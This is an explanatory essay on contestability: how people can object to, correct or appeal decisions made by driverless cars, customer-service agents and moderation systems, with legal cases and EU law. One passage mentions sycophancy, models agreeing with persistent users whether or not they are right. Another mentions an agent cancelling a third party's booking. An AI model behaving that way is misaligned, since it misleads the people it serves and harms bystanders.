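# Arguing with an AI while it decides: what people can question, correct or renegotiate in vehicles, chat agents and automated moderation

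## What it means to argue with a decision in progress

Contestability means that people affected by a system's decisions can challenge them and get them changed. This includes people who don't use the system, such as a cyclist next to a driverless taxi. Scholars and lawyers developed the idea mainly for automated decisions about loans, jobs, welfare and online posts, where the usual remedy is to complain after the decision has taken effect. AI systems now also drive cars and issue refunds, and a person can sometimes see what such a system is about to do and disagree before it acts. Whether the disagreement makes any difference depends largely on the operator, the company or body that runs the system and can change its settings.

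### The driver and the clerk

People already argue with decisions in progress when a human makes them. A passenger in a New York taxi who dislikes the driver's route can name another one. The *Yellow Taxi Passenger Bill of Rights*, a notice from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, gives riders the right to "follow the route of your choice". The city's code requires owners to post these rights in the back of the cab. It also entitles the passenger to a driver who obeys all traffic laws, so a passenger who chooses the route still may not order the driver through a red light.

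An applicant at a benefits office cannot direct the clerk, but before he signs a refusal, she can tell him that the file shows the wrong income. According to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), best practice in Australian administrative law is to warn a person that a decision will probably go against them and let them respond before it is made.

A good clerk responds to such a challenge by listening to the applicant's reason, explaining which fact in the file counts towards a refusal so that she knows what to dispute, and checking her claim against a payslip. If the rule fits her case badly, he may use discretion. He can also leave the file open until she brings the missing paper, or pass it to a supervisor if the matter exceeds his authority. A taxi driver does a shorter version of this in a few seconds. He listens, mentions that the bridge is closed, looks at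 the road sign and slows down before the junction.

*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) explains why software has trouble matching this. It borrows from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for the police officers, teachers and judges who turn written policy into decisions about particular people. When a case is unusual, these officials rethink what the policy means before they decide. A trained classifier applies a boundary already set by its training, and its developers can adjust that boundary only after a decision, often only after a wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, Facebook began to allow pictures of breastfeeding, and its human moderators had to work out whether this exception to the nudity rule covered a baby who was not actually feeding, or an older child. An algorithm removed some of the same pictures,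 in line with its training.

The argument fits the classifiers of 2019 better than a language model that reads the policy and the customer's explanation together, because such a model can at least take a new reason into account before it acts. Human discretion is also a flawed standard. It benefits people who ask for it, and Alkhatib and Bernstein note that women ask for exceptions less often than men, which can turn a teacher's or official's flexibility into a bias. A machine that gave in to objections just as readily could reproduce that pattern.

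### Five ways of pushing back

"Arguing" covers several acts that make different demands on a system.

| Term | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Gives a command that stops or replaces a decision, without a reason | "Stop here." |
| Correction | Supplies new information or an instruction meant to change a decision still in progress | "The entrance is on the other side." |
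| Objection | Claims, with a reason, that a decision is wrong | "You are refusing me over a job I no longer have." |
| Renegotiation | Settles with the other side on a decision that neither proposed at first | The passenger wants the coast road and the driver the motorway; they take the motorway as far as the airport. |
| Appeal | Asks for a review of a decision that has already taken effect | A letter to a tribunal after the refusal |

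A system may allow one of these and none of the others. The pull-over button in a driverless taxi such as Waymo's is an override, which the rider can use without giving a reason. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, allows some correction but almost no objection. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an order database.) A customer can change the address, the payment method or the options of an item before the order ships. But the agent may cancel an order for only two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", so a customer with any other complaint has to pick one of those or keep the order.

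Renegotiation is harder to find outside research proposals. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a system that lays out its reasoning as a graph of arguments that support or attack each other. The user can add a premise or change the strength of an argument, and a solver then recalculates which conclusions still stand.

The difference between an override and an objection matters in law. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to generic opposition to the outcome. On that reading, a person who can only press "stop" or say "no" has not contested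 the decision, because contesting it involves exchanging arguments about the case.

### Goal, manner and stopping

People also differ in whether they want to change the goal, the way of reaching it, or the decision to continue at all. A taxi passenger, for example, may want a different destination, a different street to the same destination, or to get out.

A simulated customer in *τ²-Bench* wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If the shop cannot do that, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise, he wants to keep everything. The retail policy sends the refund for a cancelled order back to the original payment method, which does not meet his condition. An agent that picked up the word "cancel" but missed the condition would cancel the order against his wishes.

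Operators have reason to treat these requests differently. A new destination usually concerns only the passenger, while a request to drive faster or change lanes affects other people on the road. Even a request to stop can cause problems if granted immediately. A car should not stop in the middle of a junction, and an agent that halts halfway through an exchange may leave the customer with neither the goods nor the money.

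Moderation is different because the person who wrote a post did not ask for the screening or choose its goal. That person can argue that the rule does not cover the post or that a warning label would do instead of removal, or can withdraw the post. Chat agents can put people in a similar position. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The user can still change the instruction, but the passenger who loses the seat may not know that an agent was involved.

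### The decision window

The decision window is the time between the first sign of what a system will do and the point when its action becomes hard to undo. Its length varies greatly.

In an illustrative example, a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, when its screen shows a left turn 140 metres ahead. To enter the turn at 5 metres per second with gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, the car has to start slowing (14² − 5²) / (2 × 2) ≈ 43 metres before the corner. It reaches that point about 7 seconds after the turn appears on the screen, and the corner some 4.5 seconds later. A passenger who knows that the side street is closed can say so during those 7 seconds with almost no disruption to the drive. Saying "don't turn, that street is closed" takes two or three seconds, which leaves the system about four to interpret the sentence and check the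 road ahead. Once the car is braking, it can often still go straight on, but it will have slowed down unnecessarily. After it has entered the street, the same words amount to a request for a new route.

A refund in a chat proceeds more slowly. Under the *τ²-Bench* policy, the agent identifies the customer, looks up the order, lists the details of what it is about to do and waits for an explicit "yes". Once the agent has given that list, the customer can object at any point before saying "yes". The money may then take five to seven business days to arrive, but the customer does not have those days to object, because the order now has the status "cancelled" and the agent can generally act only on pending or delivered orders. The payment company Stripe's *Canceling a refund* tells merchants that they have "a very short window" to cancel a refund after sending it, but customers do not have that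 option.

*τ-Voice* (2026), a test for agents that talk with customers aloud, also uses the confirmation rule. How much the rule protects customers depends on what they see or hear before saying yes. Shi and DiFranzo warn that "shall I proceed?" may leave out too much, and want the agent to show the exact order, the final price and any restrictions. They write that a check after payment "records consent too late".

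Users may have no time to object before a platform decides what to do with a post. The user presses "publish", a classifier scores the post, and the platform shows it, restricts it or takes it down. YouTube, as Alkhatib and Bernstein describe it, runs machine-learning systems over each uploaded video and withholds advertising from those that break its guidelines for advertisers. If users first learn of a decision from a notice that it has been made, they can only appeal, which many platforms allow. A platform can give users a chance to object earlier, when it could still affect the decision, by warning them before publication or by holding a doubtful post and asking them about it.

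In Amsterdam's parking enforcement, an inspector can correct a mistake before a fine is issued, but the motorist can object only afterwards. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A car with cameras scans number plates and checks them against a national parking register. The motorist has five minutes after the scan to pay. If no payment arrives, a human inspector looks at four photographs to see whether the plate is right and whether the car was, say, unloading or waiting at a traffic light. In doubtful cases, the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter. Once the fine goes out, the motorist has six weeks to appeal. The motorist knows best why the car was there, but the process has no earlier step for explaining it.

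Public documents about AI agents seldom show when the chance to challenge a decision ends. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty sources clearly described the tools an agent can use, and 37 clearly described the records of its actions. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 a way to repair the damage, and 1 a way to challenge what the agent had done. That one source was a general work on contestable design and did not describe an agent. The counts measure what an outsider can find out, not what exists, because operators may have controls that they do not publish. They also reflect the judgment of one person, who did most of the coding, and a set of sources that Shi and DiFranzo chose for their detail.

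### What scholars mean by contestability

Most definitions of contestability leave room for a challenge before the decision is final. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that the means to contest a decision should be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. His minimum test is that users and third parties can effectively obtain human intervention in an automated decision. Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", with a procedure that connects the people subject to decisions to the humans in control. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) draws on interviews about forensic software with people working in American public defence. It sorts the kinds of contestation in the literature by who contests, what they contest and when, and lists "during decision-making"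 as one of the times.

In both Almada's test and the definition from Alfrink and colleagues, a human receives the objection. Neither settles whether it would be enough to tell the machine that it is wrong and have it change course.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) applies contestability to decisions that have already been made. It defines the term as providing information that gives a person sufficient basis to demand that a decision be revoked. The paper contrasts this with recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, as when a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. A passenger who says "don't turn here" is doing neither, because she wants to change a decision that is still being made.

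Outside philosophy, too, people usually think of contesting a decision as something done afterwards. In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on a proposed AI ethics framework that listed contestability among its eight principles. It received more than 130 written submissions from companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses the 65 of the 116 published submissions that discussed contestability. A majority treated it as "a post-hoc mechanism such as an appeal process" and not as something to design into the system. Most of the forms of review they proposed already exist for human decisions: internal complaints procedures, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts. Among the few exceptions, the AI Now Institute, a research group, suggested building due process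 into the system itself, and some health organisations considered how clinicians might dispute an output while using the tool.

Lyons and colleagues suggest that respondents may have fallen back on the procedures they knew. The consultation may also have steered them, since the government's paper described its tool for recourse as "avenues for appeal". Several of the words the researchers used to select submissions, such as "redress" and "compensation", also refer to what happens after a decision. The respondents were mostly academics and businesses, so the finding shows what many of the organisations likely to build or regulate these systems had in mind when they endorsed the principle, but little about what passengers, customers or benefit claimants would want.

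There are four positions on what operators should offer instead of, or alongside, an appeal. Some people think a system should hear the objection before the decision takes effect, as a fair official would. Others prefer to decide first and review afterwards, because decisions are often too numerous or too urgent to wait for an argument. A third group wants a stop button and a human on the line, so that the affected person can halt the machine without arguing with it and somebody with authority can sort out the rest. The most recent proposal is to let people correct the machine in conversation, whether it is a chat agent or a car run by a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and words and outputs movements. Which approach is best depends partly on whether deployed systems can take in an objection and act on it in time, and on whether a model can distinguish a good objection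 from a merely persistent one, given sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to whether or not that person is right. It also depends on whether being heard changes people's trust and sense of fairness, and on whether objecting in the moment corrects more errors than it causes.

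## The case for hearing the objection before the decision takes effect

Supporters of a prior hearing want operators to announce a decision, give the reasons and wait for an answer before acting. Judges and public lawyers developed much of this idea for decisions made by human officials, and its best-known American source is a court case about welfare payments.

### Goldberg v. Kelly

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case brought by New York City residents after officials had stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments. One of the 20 plaintiffs, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. Officials resumed the payments the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had settled whether he used drugs.

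When the suits began, officials did not have to give notice or a hearing before they ended someone's aid. The city then adopted a procedure, and the Court had to decide whether it was adequate. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient first had to discuss them with that person. If the caseworker still wanted to end the aid, and a supervisor agreed, the supervisor sent the recipient a letter with the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could add a written statement. If that official upheld the decision, the aid stopped immediately. The recipient could get a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, with oral evidence and cross-examination, only after the aid had stopped. Recipients who won received the payments they had missed. Under the rules, the hearing was due within 10 working days of the request and a decision within another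 12, but officials did not meet those deadlines.

New York already offered a written objection before the decision and a full hearing after it. The U.S. Supreme Court found this insufficient because an eligible person who loses welfare loses "the very means by which to live while he waits" for the hearing. Searching for food and rent also leaves less time and energy to fight the decision. A company that loses a government contract, by contrast, can usually survive the dispute.

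The city's welfare commissioner replied that most people accept a termination without challenging it, so holding hearings only afterwards saves money and staff time. The Court agreed that prior hearings cost more, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It held that the recipient's interest in uninterrupted aid and the state's interest in not ending aid by mistake together outweighed the expense.

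The Court did not ask for a trial. The hearing had to include:

- notice in good time, with detailed reasons for ending the aid
- a chance to speak to the person who decides, present evidence and question opposing witnesses
- permission to bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to provide one
- a decision based only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, with a short statement of reasons
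- an impartial decision maker who had taken no part in the decision under review

The Court required that recipients be allowed to speak because many could not write effectively and had no professional help. Recipients also cannot adapt a written statement to what the decision maker seems to find important. The caseworker could not be left to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. A text box on an online form has much the same weakness as New York's written statement, since applicants have to guess which point matters.

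Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe to people who could never pay it back. Suppose officials propose to end aid in 100 cases and are wrong in 10, and hearings delay the outcome by a month at $500 per person. The state pays out $45,000 it does not owe, and 10 eligible people avoid a month without income. Black also predicted that officials would respond by investigating applicants exhaustively before admitting them, so that many needy people would wait longer for aid or never receive it.

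The ruling has limits as a model for AI systems. It applies to governments, so a shop or a taxi company has no duty under it. Even in 1970 the Court accepted that officials may act first when the public is in danger, as when they seize food unfit to eat. In 1976, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it declined to extend the requirement of a prior hearing to disability benefits.

### Three reasons to listen first

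Every system makes some mistakes, and correcting one before the decision takes effect means changing a record. Afterwards, somebody also has to repair the damage, and money cannot repair all of it. Back payments, for example, come too late for someone who has already lost a flat. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau and Dempsey, 2024), an article about government systems, lists some of the consequences of errors: missed rent and possible eviction, medication that people can no longer afford, and less help at home for disabled people with eating and washing.

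Later review also does nothing for people who never ask for it. Lyons and colleagues describe Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare debts. The government sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although it should have had to prove the debt. Many recipients never contested the letters. A tribunal overturned some of the debts, but the government kept using the system until a class action forced it to concede that the system was unlawful. In a survey of social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, 245 people had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply.

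People who do not appeal may not answer an advance warning either. A warning helps them only if the operator does not treat silence as agreement. Even under *Goldberg*, the recipient had to ask for a hearing. An operator could require stronger evidence before acting against someone who has not replied, or try to reach them another way.

A second argument is that the affected person often has information the system lacks. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of errors that designers should expect. The training data may be biased or irrelevant, or the software may misstate the law. The information about an individual may be false, incomplete, or true but irrelevant. An official may misread the machine's recommendation. A tool that works with probabilities will also get some cases wrong even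 when everyone does their job perfectly.

An applicant can often spot a false or missing detail about herself immediately, and a hearing before the decision takes effect lets her correct it while that can still prevent harm. Engineers may be unable to find such an error by examining the model because, as Huang and Grote point out, the source of a mistake sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic. The applicant is much less likely to notice biased training data, which may become visible only when someone compares many cases. The case for a prior hearing is therefore strongest for mistakes about a particular person and weaker for faults in the model.

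The third argument concerns respect, and it would hold even if the objector were wrong. Kars Alfrink, a design researcher in Delft, writes in the poster *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022), "To ensure artificial intelligence systems respect people's autonomy, they must be contestable." His doctoral thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), gives the reasoning. Autonomy means governing oneself, which requires having one's own values and being able to act on them. A system respects autonomy if the people subject to it could reasonably endorse it. That depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and how it spreads the burden between groups. To assess a decision and act on that assessment, people need information about it and some control over it, and a chance to contest the decision gives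 them both.

Lyons and colleagues likewise separate contesting as a protection against error from contesting as a right. On the second view, people would be entitled to an answer even from a perfectly accurate system. But a fair appeal after the decision also treats the person as someone with reasons of her own, so respect alone does not settle when she should get that answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on similar values, including voice and respectful treatment, and asks for a prompt and impartial reconsideration, which can take place after the decision. Showing that the hearing should come first also requires the argument from cost. Experiments can test whether people feel more fairly treated when someone hears them.

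### Explanations and justifications

A hearing is of little use to someone who does not know what to argue against. An explanation in the technical sense describes how a result arose, whereas a justification gives reasons for thinking it is right.

Suppose an agency plans to cut a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 30. In an explanation, the agency might tell her that the model gave most weight to her mobility score and number of hospital visits. This may be true, but it gives her nothing to dispute. In a justification, the agency would tell her that the rules allow 30 hours for people who can dress without help and that, according to her assessment, she can. She could then reply that she cannot dress alone, that the agency has misread the rule, or that she has another need the rule also covers.

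Several researchers think that only the second kind fully equips someone to object. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) find this view in their literature review, *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, write that contesting a decision requires "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency of the system. The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing how the algorithm works.

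This slightly underrates explanations. If the agency lists the data it used, the woman may see that it has somebody else's hospital record. But she cannot learn from the list whether hospital visits should count at all.

The same gap affects counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in a person's circumstances would have produced a different result. Huang and Grote note that these explanations are appealing because developers can produce them without opening up the model. But if the woman is told "with two more hospital visits you would have kept 40 hours," she still does not know whether 30 is wrong. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the researchers who proposed the method in 2017 suggested it could help people contest decisions but did not say when a challenge based on such an explanation should succeed.

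*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test a decision against the rules without first explaining the model. The operator's lawyers and programmers translate the relevant law into precise conditions, called a compliance contract. The paper's example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline first said that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa, but said that the use of an algorithm had no bearing on its decision.

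A compliance contract for such a system might require the airline to sell all the cheaper seats before it offers more expensive ones, and to keep the price range of each class within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. Someone who contests a fare can then ask whether it met both requirements. The method suits clear rules about the system's own behaviour, but works less well for rules that depend on extensive knowledge of the outside world, such as what a particular patient needs.

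Aler Tubella and colleagues intend the check mainly for decisions that people have already contested. They add that an operator could run it on every decision, or every critical one, before the system acts, but that this could slow the system considerably and cost more than paying for the occasional violation. A supporter of prior hearings can accept that trade-off when the decision concerns an air fare but reject it when someone could lose their rent money.

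### Building the hearing into the system

A legal right to object achieves little if the software has no way to receive the objection. Almada's remedy is to build in the means to contest at every stage, an approach called contestability by design. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, he gives two reasons why a right to human intervention is not enough by itself. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Second, people may lack the information to use it, and the human who steps in may bring new biases. Designers therefore also need to measure whether intervention improves the results.

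Alfrink turns the principle into tasks for each stage of a project.

| Stage | What designers should do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Anticipate harms; settle who can contest what, who is accountable and what kind of review follows; refuse to accept a finished system without these |
| Choosing data and model | Let affected people or their representatives argue about how the system will describe them |
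| Building and testing | Collect their feedback while there is still time and money to change the design |
| After launch | Watch for unfair results, and use corrections and appeals to improve the system |

The finished system should have five features: safeguards on what it can do alone, controls for correcting a decision, explanations, a way to request human intervention, and tools that let outsiders examine the system as a whole. A second program could serve as a safeguard by checking each decision and passing disagreements to a person. If people cannot override a decision directly, the controls may at least let them add missing context.

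Much of this work takes place before the system decides anything about anyone. At that stage people object to a rule itself, whereas the plaintiffs in *Goldberg* objected to how a rule was applied to them. An early objection can still prevent many later ones. Alfrink recounts that Amsterdam introduced its parking camera cars without a human check, and that it became clear only after launch that a car's circumstances might exempt it from a fine. The city then added the inspectors and a web page where drivers can see the photographs and object. Delivery drivers, who stop at the kerb to unload every day, could have raised the problem during planning.

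Another of Alfrink's Amsterdam cases shows why explaining a decision can disappoint people who cannot change it. Some of the city's charging points for electric cars vary their speed with the supply of renewable energy and the capacity of the grid. Designers built a display that explained the charging speed to drivers in real time. The display did not help drivers enough with their plans, partly because of when and how they got the information and partly because they could not change what the charger did.

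At a two-day workshop in the United States in January 2024, government officials, technology companies, researchers, lawyers and advocates discussed how people could contest automated government decisions. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency, which runs public health insurance for people on low incomes, after it adopted a new automated method of assessing need. Her account appears in the organisers' Lawfare article *Challenging the Machine*, which predates Landau and Dempsey's article of the same title.

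The organisers, Landau and colleagues, then published 17 recommendations. They want agencies to tell people that an automated process is involved and what they must present to contest its result. Designers should choose techniques that affected people can understand, test the objection process on real cases before launch, and remain able to withdraw a system that proves too hard to contest. The system should give the same output for the same input, so that a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. If people often challenge the results, the agency should look for a flaw in the design.

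Their ninth recommendation, which bears most directly on what an objector may bring up, is that the factors a program considers must not replace the criteria in the law. If the legal test for a benefit is "medical necessity", a model may estimate it from diagnoses and past treatment, but an applicant with a right to contest the decision must be able to show necessity in other ways, such as with a doctor's letter about a symptom for which the model has no field. A form that only lets her correct the data already in the system would not satisfy the recommendation.

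The recommendations are less definite about timing. Under them, an agency would notify the public before adopting a system, but would notify individuals after an automated process had decided their cases. An agency could follow most of the 17 points and still hold hearings after the decision.

### Time to object and someone to listen

A hearing before a decision takes effect is useful only if people have enough time to object. New York's letter gave people seven days, while a passenger in a car that is about to turn may have seven seconds. Moreira and colleagues accept that some systems, such as trading bots, act too fast for people to challenge them in real time.

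There are some answers to this problem. Operators often control the length of the window, and can hold a refund request or a doubtful post for a day at little risk. They can consult affected people during design, as Almada and Alfrink recommend, or check critical decisions automatically against a compliance contract. None of these helps with a fact that arises at the last moment. A passenger consulted two years earlier could not have known that a street would be closed today, so her hearing can be no longer than a sentence that the car can process while driving.

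The person who hears the objection must also be able to change the result. Landau and Dempsey imagine a loan officer who may approve only applicants with an automated credit score above 580. An applicant with a score of exactly 580 can explain her circumstances, but the officer has to refuse her, so in effect the algorithm has made the decision. Supporters say such a meeting is not a hearing, and it would not count under Sarra's reading of the right to contest either. On this view, the operator has to give the officer authority to depart from the score, or pass the applicant to someone who has it.

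Under *Goldberg*, the person who hears the objection should also have had no part in the decision. This is awkward for chat agents, because a customer who disputes a refusal in a chat is usually talking to the agent that issued it. A second model or a human could review the refusal instead. That would be excessive for a wrong delivery address, and the Court thought informal procedures sufficient even for welfare. The case for a separate reviewer is stronger when the stakes are higher and when the agent is less likely to reverse itself.

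Finding enough people to hear objections is harder. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, warns that human review of algorithmic decisions could be far too much work for a team of people. Supporters hope that better design will reduce the number of objections and that each one will help fix the system for everybody else. But AI also makes objections easier to write. Landau and colleagues raise the possibility that bots could flood government agencies with comments, a problem they call "out-of-control" contestability. So far, they recommend only more research on it.

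## The case for deciding first and reviewing afterwards

Some operators have too few reviewers, so they act first and hear only the people who complain. If most people accept a decision without challenging it, as New York's welfare commissioner said of those who lost their aid, asking everyone for a reply first would delay many decisions that nobody disputes. Waiting can also hurt people. If a link to a fake bank website stays up for a day while the person who posted it prepares an answer, thieves may empty several readers' accounts.

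Under much of the law on online content, platforms decide first and review afterwards. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that wants to keep its protection from lawsuits must promptly remove a post after a valid complaint from the copyright owner. The person who posted it can then send a counter-notice, and the platform puts the post back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

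*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons and colleagues of what this procedure needs to be fair. The operator notifies people of a decision, tells them that they can contest it, explains it and gives them a way to start a review. The European Union now requires something close to this from online platforms.

### From the classifier to the dispute body

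Suppose a woman posts a photograph of a friend's birthday cake with the caption "I will kill you for this, I'm on a diet." A classifier estimates a 93% chance that the post breaks the rule against threats. The platform automatically removes posts that score 90% or more and sends those between 60% and 90% to a human moderator. It therefore removes her post within seconds, before any human has read it.

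The operator chooses the threshold by comparing two kinds of harm. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *L* the harm of leaving up a post that does, and *R* the harm of removing one that does not. Removing the post does less harm on average than leaving it up when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or when *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *L*). A threshold of 90% fits an operator that considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a missed violation. If the operator considers a missed violation four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold falls to 20%, and the operator will remove many posts that probably don't break the rule.

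A working appeal lowers the threshold for removing a post. If quick restoration halves the harm of a wrongful removal, the threshold drops from 90% to about 82%, so the operator can justify removing more posts. But if the appeal does not work in practice, the operator has lowered the threshold on the basis of a benefit that authors do not receive.

The woman in Lyon learns of the removal from a notice. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" no later than when the restriction begins. The platform must tell her what it has done and for how long, which facts it relied on, and which law or platform rule she broke. It must also say if it used automated tools to find the post or decide about it, and explain how she can challenge the decision.

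Under Article 20, she then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. If her complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision "without undue delay". Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The law requires "timely" handling but does not specify a number of days.

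According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog article based on Canadian news reports, Jasmine Ault in Toronto complained to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and learned within minutes that it had closed her case. But Camille Hanson, who teaches English online, waited a week for Meta to refuse her complaint, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a New York Times report.

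If the platform rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets the woman in Lyon take it to any outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified for this kind of dispute. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex case. She pays nothing or a small fee, and the platform covers the body's fees if she wins. The platform must take part in good faith, but only a court can force it to restore the post. She may go to court at any stage.

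If the platform takes a week and the dispute body uses its full 90 days, the cake photograph goes back up more than three months after the birthday. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties in Articles 20 and 21, so on a small forum she might get only the notice and have to go to court to challenge the removal.

### The three weights in Mathews v. Eldridge

American constitutional law has a test for deciding when a hearing can come after a decision. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the agency reviewing his case wrote that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and invited him to send more information. He replied in writing, disputing part of its account of his condition, but the agency stopped his benefits. He could get a hearing with oral evidence only after that.

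The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) upheld this procedure by six votes to two. The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of those safeguards

Disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected recipients to have other resources or be able to apply for welfare. The decision to stop benefits rested largely on medical reports, which a person can answer on paper more easily than an accusation of lying. Anyone who won the later hearing received full back payment. The Court acknowledged that people commonly waited more than a year after losing their benefits for a final decision.

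Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that the family had to sleep in one bed. The majority had reasoned about what usually happens to disabled workers, but Eldridge's case turned out worse.

The ruling does not bind private platforms, but the three weights are useful for comparing their decisions with those of a benefits agency.

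A person usually loses little when a platform deletes one of their comments. Software may miss a joke, so hearing the person's explanation first would prevent some errors. But a large platform would have to wait for a huge number of people, many of them spammers, while their comments continued to harm other users. This favours removing the comment first and reviewing the decision quickly afterwards. The case for removing first is weaker if the comment is a candidate's reply to an accusation on the eve of an election, because the candidate has much more to lose from a delay.

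A suspended seller has more at stake. If a marketplace's software flags a shop as possibly selling counterfeit headphones and suspends it, the shop loses its income immediately, and winning an appeal does not bring back the customers who bought elsewhere. The seller can often settle the question with an invoice from the manufacturer, so asking first would prevent many mistakes with little effort. The marketplace could hide the headphones straight away to protect buyers and give the seller two days to send the invoice before suspending the whole shop.

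Some benefits can be stopped before a hearing and others cannot, as *Goldberg* and *Mathews* show. The claimant's need matters most, followed by the kind of dispute. A claimant can correct a wrong income figure with a document, but if she is accused of secretly living with a partner, the outcome depends on whether the official believes her. Automation may also have changed the third factor, the cost to the agency, since 1976. If software can draft the warning, read the reply and find the payslip in it, a written exchange before the cut-off costs much less than it did when clerks handled every letter.

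The test has no common unit for a family's rent and an agency's budget, so much depends on who weighs them. In *Mathews*, judges weighed the government's costs against Eldridge's interests. A platform that applies the same test to its own procedures has a direct interest in overstating its costs.

### What European law gives people, and when

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An operator may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the operator relies on a contract or consent, paragraph 3 gives the person three rights, including the right to contest the decision. When it relies on a law, as a benefits agency generally would, that law must contain its own safeguards. Suspending a seller's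 main source of income may well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but deleting one comment usually is not.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that the regulation does not prescribe a procedure for contesting a decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* distinguishes contestation rules, which fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance, from contestation standards, which grant the right and leave the details for later. Article 22(3) is a standard, so an operator can hear someone before or after the decision takes effect. The Digital Services Act comes closer to a rule, and its procedure begins once the platform has acted.

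Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to have a decision explained, but not to have it changed. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that help assess job applicants, borrowers or claims for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems does not include ordinary content moderation.

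Sellers have an older and stronger protection in the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. Under Article 4, a marketplace that wants to stop serving a seller entirely must give its reasons at least 30 days in advance. The seller can use that time to clarify the facts through the marketplace's complaint system. The notice period does not apply to repeated violations or where the law requires faster action. For a lesser restriction, the marketplace may give its reasons when the restriction begins.

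| Right | Can the person use it before the decision takes effect? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3): human intervention, expressing a view, contesting | Possibly; the text neither requires nor excludes it |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Only if the operator pauses between making the decision and carrying it out |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17: statement of reasons | No right to reply first, though the platform may send the notice early |
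| Digital Services Act, Article 20: internal complaint | No, unless the platform announces a decision and delays it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21: outside dispute body | In practice no |
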